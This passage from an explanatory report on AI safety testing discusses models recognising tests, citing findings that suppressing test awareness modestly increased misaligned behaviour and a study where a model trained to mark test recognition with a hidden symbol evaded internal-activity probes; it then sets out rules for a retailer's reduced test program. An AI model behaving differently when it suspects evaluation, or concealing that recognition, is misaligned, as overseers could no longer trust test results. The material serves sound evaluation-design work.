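The Sonnet 5 result is an example of the problem, because some of the improvement could reflect better recognition of tests. The evidence on how much recognition affects behaviour is mixed. Anthropic judged the effects in Opus 4.8 to be modest. *Claude Opus 4.6*, by thezvi, quotes Anthropic's finding that suppressing the internal signs of test awareness modestly increased some kinds of misaligned behaviour, including cooperation with harmful system prompts. Anthropic also suggested that suspecting a test may be part of how the model recognises misuse, in which case it would help with real attackers too. Donnelly and colleagues cite other work in which adding or removing statements of test awareness had at most a small effect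 on open models' answers. But the retailer's margin is only half a point, so even a modest effect could matter.

Reading a model's internal activity does not yet solve the measurement problem. Donnelly and colleagues trained an open model with 27 billion parameters to add the symbol § to its answer when it recognised a test, without mentioning the test in its reasoning. They tried three families of methods for predicting the symbol from the model's internal activity before it appeared. None worked reliably, though the researchers considered this an easy case. The result covers only one specially trained model, but it is a reason not to treat the absence of internal signs of test recognition as proof that a model did not recognise a test.

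In the same experiment's main setting, the model added the symbol to 99.7% of answers on a standard multiple-choice exam but to only 14.8% of answers in real conversations between users and a chatbot. Tests that look like ordinary use should therefore be harder for a model to recognise. The retailer has an advantage here because it can build hazard prompts from past customer conversations, with personal details removed and the original spelling mistakes left in.

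It should also estimate awareness in both versions by checking their reasoning and asking them afterwards. Under the proposal, a clear change in either rate is a reason to set aside the before-and-after comparison, even if every safety score has improved. The retailer would then have to rely more on staged release, where the new version deals with real customers.

### When the reduced program stops

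Some unexpected test results have ordinary explanations. For example, the assistant might refuse more requests because somebody loaded the wrong filter. The retailer should test such an explanation before relying on it. In this case, it can load the right filter and repeat the affected tests. If the filter was the cause, the difference should disappear.

If no explanation passes such a check, the retailer has to repeat the full program. It revisits the analysis of what could go wrong, adds tests for the new behaviour, lets the red team choose what to attack, and writes a new safety case. The old version can stay in service meanwhile, unless the surprise has revealed a fault in it too.

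The rule is expensive, and a retailer under pressure to release will be tempted to call a strange result harmless. Someone outside the team that made the update should therefore decide whether an explanation is good enough and record why.
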